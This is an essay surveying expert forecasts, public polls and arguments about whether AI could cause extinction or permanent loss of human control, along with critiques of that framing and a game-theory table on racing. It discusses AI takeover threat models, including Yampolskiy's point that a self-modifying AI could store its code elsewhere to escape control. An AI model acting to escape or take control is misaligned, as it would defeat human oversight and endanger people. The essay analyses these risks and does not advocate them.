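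The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university said between 60% and 80%, while others called the risk low. A third group declined to give a number because too little is known. That may be the most defensible answer, but any average of the estimates leaves it out.

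### How AI compares with earlier technologies

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project as an attempt to map the full range of expert views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median member expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That is well short of the most consequential event in history, since every century presumably has such a technology. The forecast also stops at 2040, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 could agree with it and still accept the whole claim.

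Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) write in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that many leading researchers expect AI to exceed the impact of all previous technological revolutions. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers from universities and the main AI companies, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but they disagreed about what would happen after that, which is the question that matters most for the claim.

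Economists expect much less, at least in the near term. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and other researchers asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to predict AI's economic effects. Swedroe reports in *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* that 61% of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but that experts' median forecast for American growth was only 2.5% a year. Klement writes in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that even if progress is rapid, only the AI industry's staff expected growth above 4%. He suspects that they were partly promoting their own business.

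These growth forecasts are evidence against a sudden change in how people live. They are weaker evidence against a sudden shift in power, which could happen before the economy changes.

### Why the forecasts are weak evidence

AI Impacts doesn't know what the 90% who ignored its invitation think. If the people who replied put the risk at 18% on average and everyone else would have said 5%, the true average would be about 6%. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring, but the more worried members of each group may still have been more likely to answer. The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew from, and this could make the average too low.

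Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, whereas AI researchers had said 5% on a similar question. The organisers had also changed the wording, asking what would happen if AI development went on "unimpeded". That word matters because a researcher who gives a low estimate on the standard question may think AI is safe, or may think governments will step in before it becomes dangerous.

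Wording also changes the dates people give. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. It's hard to see how both can be right, since an occupation consists of tasks. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that researchers gave similar answers to several versions of the extinction question. That consistency counts in the survey's favor, but the answers could still be wrong.

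*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that people tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, although the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. The AI Impacts surveys only partly fit this pattern, since researchers put it 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a median estimate of 2040 to 2050 from a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, so expert opinion has partly returned to where it was then.

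Some forecasters have badly underestimated AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, for 2025, its forecasters were about right on benchmark scores, underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care.

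None of this tests a forecast about lock-in. Even events a few years away can be difficult to score, and judging whether a constitution had locked in would be far harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 panel whose median expert gave a 25% chance that a government would restrict an AI system's release by 2028. On June 12, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

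It is also unclear who counts as an expert on the claim, which depends on how quickly AI will improve, how long dictatorships last, whether values converge, and how good a civilisation of digital minds would be. Someone who trains neural networks may know a lot about the first of these but has no special knowledge of the others.

### What the public thinks

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) also reports that, in the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans polled in September 2026 wanted AI development to slow down but not stop.

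In a November 2026 poll of 1,800 Russian adults, 59% thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified and 31% thought people exaggerated them, according to the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). People over 60 were much more worried than people under 30.

In polls like these, people answer questions about danger rather than superintelligence itself, and someone who fears for humanity may never have considered what could happen over a million years. Their answers matter mainly because voters can influence whether governments slow the technology down.

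### What people who build AI say

In a 2014 article for the *Independent*, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", and that it might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. Hawking had no AI company to promote, but he was not an AI expert.

The industry's best-known statement is weaker. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton all signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reproduces. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Someone could sign that and believe nuclear weapons matter just as much. By 2026, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio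 had gone further in the GovAI paper, which says an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in history.

Amodei has written more directly about permanence in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes. He hopes that democracies can turn superior AI into a "durable advantage", leading at best to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. This is close to what MacAskill calls persistent path-dependence, and Amodei would welcome it. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes Altman's view of self-improving AI as a more qualified version of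 Good's and Vinge's, in which AI speeds up science and helps people build better AI.

The warnings became much more prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as saying that, in his experience, many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

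Other staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind called the extinction warnings vague, according to a BBC report cited by Linford (2026) in *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks*.

Each of these people has something to gain or lose. Altman and Amodei need investors to believe that their companies are building something enormously important, and warning that it could end the world helps convey that. Such warnings also make regulation more likely. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress and Altman agreed. If governments acted on their warnings, both companies could lose a lot of money, unless the rules hurt smaller rivals more. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio founded a non-profit that works on safer AI, so he needs donors to take the danger seriously.

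The non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former AI company staff. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that when marketing came up, one of them, Google DeepMind researcher Mary Phuong, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary. Another interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of extinction to a coin flip. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, since it approached people it knew, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree.

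A financial motive is a reason to check somebody's argument, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right. The motives here also favor different conclusions, and Coxon made his claim while giving up his job.

### People who doubt it

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He also thinks people exaggerate what would happen if another approach succeeded. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments from hundreds of podcast interviews, and compares LeCun's reasoning with that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

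LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead. He says that every new technology has produced countermeasures, and that a person's own AI assistant would block other systems' attempts at manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. If he is right about how fast breakthroughs spread, no single power could impose its constitution on the world. But many well-armed powers could still agree to divide the future between them. His examples of countermeasures also come from a period when people invented both the technologies and the countermeasures.

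Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence permanently is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. Extraordinarily complex software would have to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, and a system that can modify itself can always store part of its code somewhere else. He offers this as a reason to fear extinction, but it is also a reason to doubt that a ruler could use AI to keep one set of values for a million years, because the ruler would need the same guarantee of permanent control. Anyone who finds his argument convincing should worry more about AI takeover and less about permanent human dictatorship.

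Koçak and colleagues found that disputes about existential risk are mainly about forecasts and what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The study drew on a single podcast, whose guests may not be typical. If the disagreement is about forecasts, evidence could eventually reduce it, but evidence about whether people can recover from losing control might arrive too late to use.

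The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts the current approach to building superintelligence more than he doubts that it can be built. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at reasoning, and that AI would need to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. Progress since then is strong evidence against the title's claim, but it less clearly refutes his advice, because the best systems now write and run computer programs as they work.

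LeCun and Marcus have interests of their own. LeCun left Meta and founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors think those models are a dead end. Marcus is famous for criticising language models.

LeCun and Marcus would have a stronger case against the claim itself if they could show that no method will ever take AI far beyond human ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that once AI reached the human level, it would be implausible for progress to stop exactly there, because several different obstacles would all have to prove insurmountable. Even if individual systems stopped improving, people could still run huge numbers of them together.

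### Whether the framing does harm

Some critics are concerned more with the claim's effects than with whether it is true. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) summarises the common complaints that talk of doomsday distracts people from the harm AI already causes and that it could lead to rules that favour large companies over small ones. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts' surveys on similar grounds.

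In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, which they connect historically to eugenics. They argue that AI companies use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for systems that hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026), Kohout, who has built AI systems herself, also looks for the ideology behind headlines about AI.

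The history of an idea can't show that it's false, and Good's argument about machines that design better machines is equally sound or unsound whoever repeats it. The accusation about responsibility, however, could be true even if superintelligence would settle the future. A company that says it is protecting the next million years may find it easier to ignore people treated unfairly this year because of its product.

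Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every case, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

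This is good evidence about ordinary readers' worries, but it doesn't show whether legislators, journalists or charities neglect present harms. Their attention is scarcer. A reader can worry about both biased hiring software and extinction, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on one has less time for the other.

AI researchers also seem able to worry about both. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts put both false information and the centralisation of power among the five most severe dangers over the next five years. The experts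 gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe in that time. But they counted $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe, which is a low threshold because a single hurricane can cost that much.

The charge that the claim encourages racing is harder to answer, because a government has a strong reason to rush if it believes that the first country to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all the others. Amadori and colleagues describe this belief as a "dominance doctrine". They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

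Suppose two equally matched countries can each be careful or rush. Winning is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both are careful, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If only one rushes, the chance is 15%, and that country wins 80% of the time when there is no catastrophe. If both rush, the chance is 25%. The table shows the expected value to one country.

| Value of losing the race | Both careful | It rushes, rival is careful | It is careful, rival rushes | Both rush |
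|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 68 | 17 | 37.5 |
| 80 | 85.5 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 67.5 |

If the loser gets nothing, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had been careful, but if losing is nearly as good as winning, each does better by being careful. So the dangerous belief is that the winner takes everything. A government could think superintelligence would be the most consequential event in history and still want to slow down, if it thought the main danger was a catastrophe that would hit both sides.

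People who accept the claim disagree about whether to race to build superintelligence or slow down. Aschenbrenner wants America to win the race and then offer its rivals a deal. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that building superintelligence with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Irving thinks AI companies exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement to slow down, and that one of them could stop on its own.

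Defenders of the claim reply that understating the stakes is also harmful. If there is a real chance that superintelligence would settle the future, people who dismiss it as hype will do nothing to influence the outcome. One argument in the discussion of Hanania's essay is that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance justify much the same policy, because both are far too high and the aim should be to cut them by several orders of magnitude. Someone who doubts the experts' numbers can therefore still support a serious effort to reduce the risk.

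That reply works best for precautions with few side effects, such as safety research, which 72% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted more of. It works less well for measures that put AI under the control of a few companies or one government. LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". MacAskill has much the same fear for the opposite reason, because he thinks superintelligence might be powerful enough to make that control permanent. If the risk of AI takeover is 2%, a licensing system that left one company in charge of the most advanced AI could add more danger than it removed.
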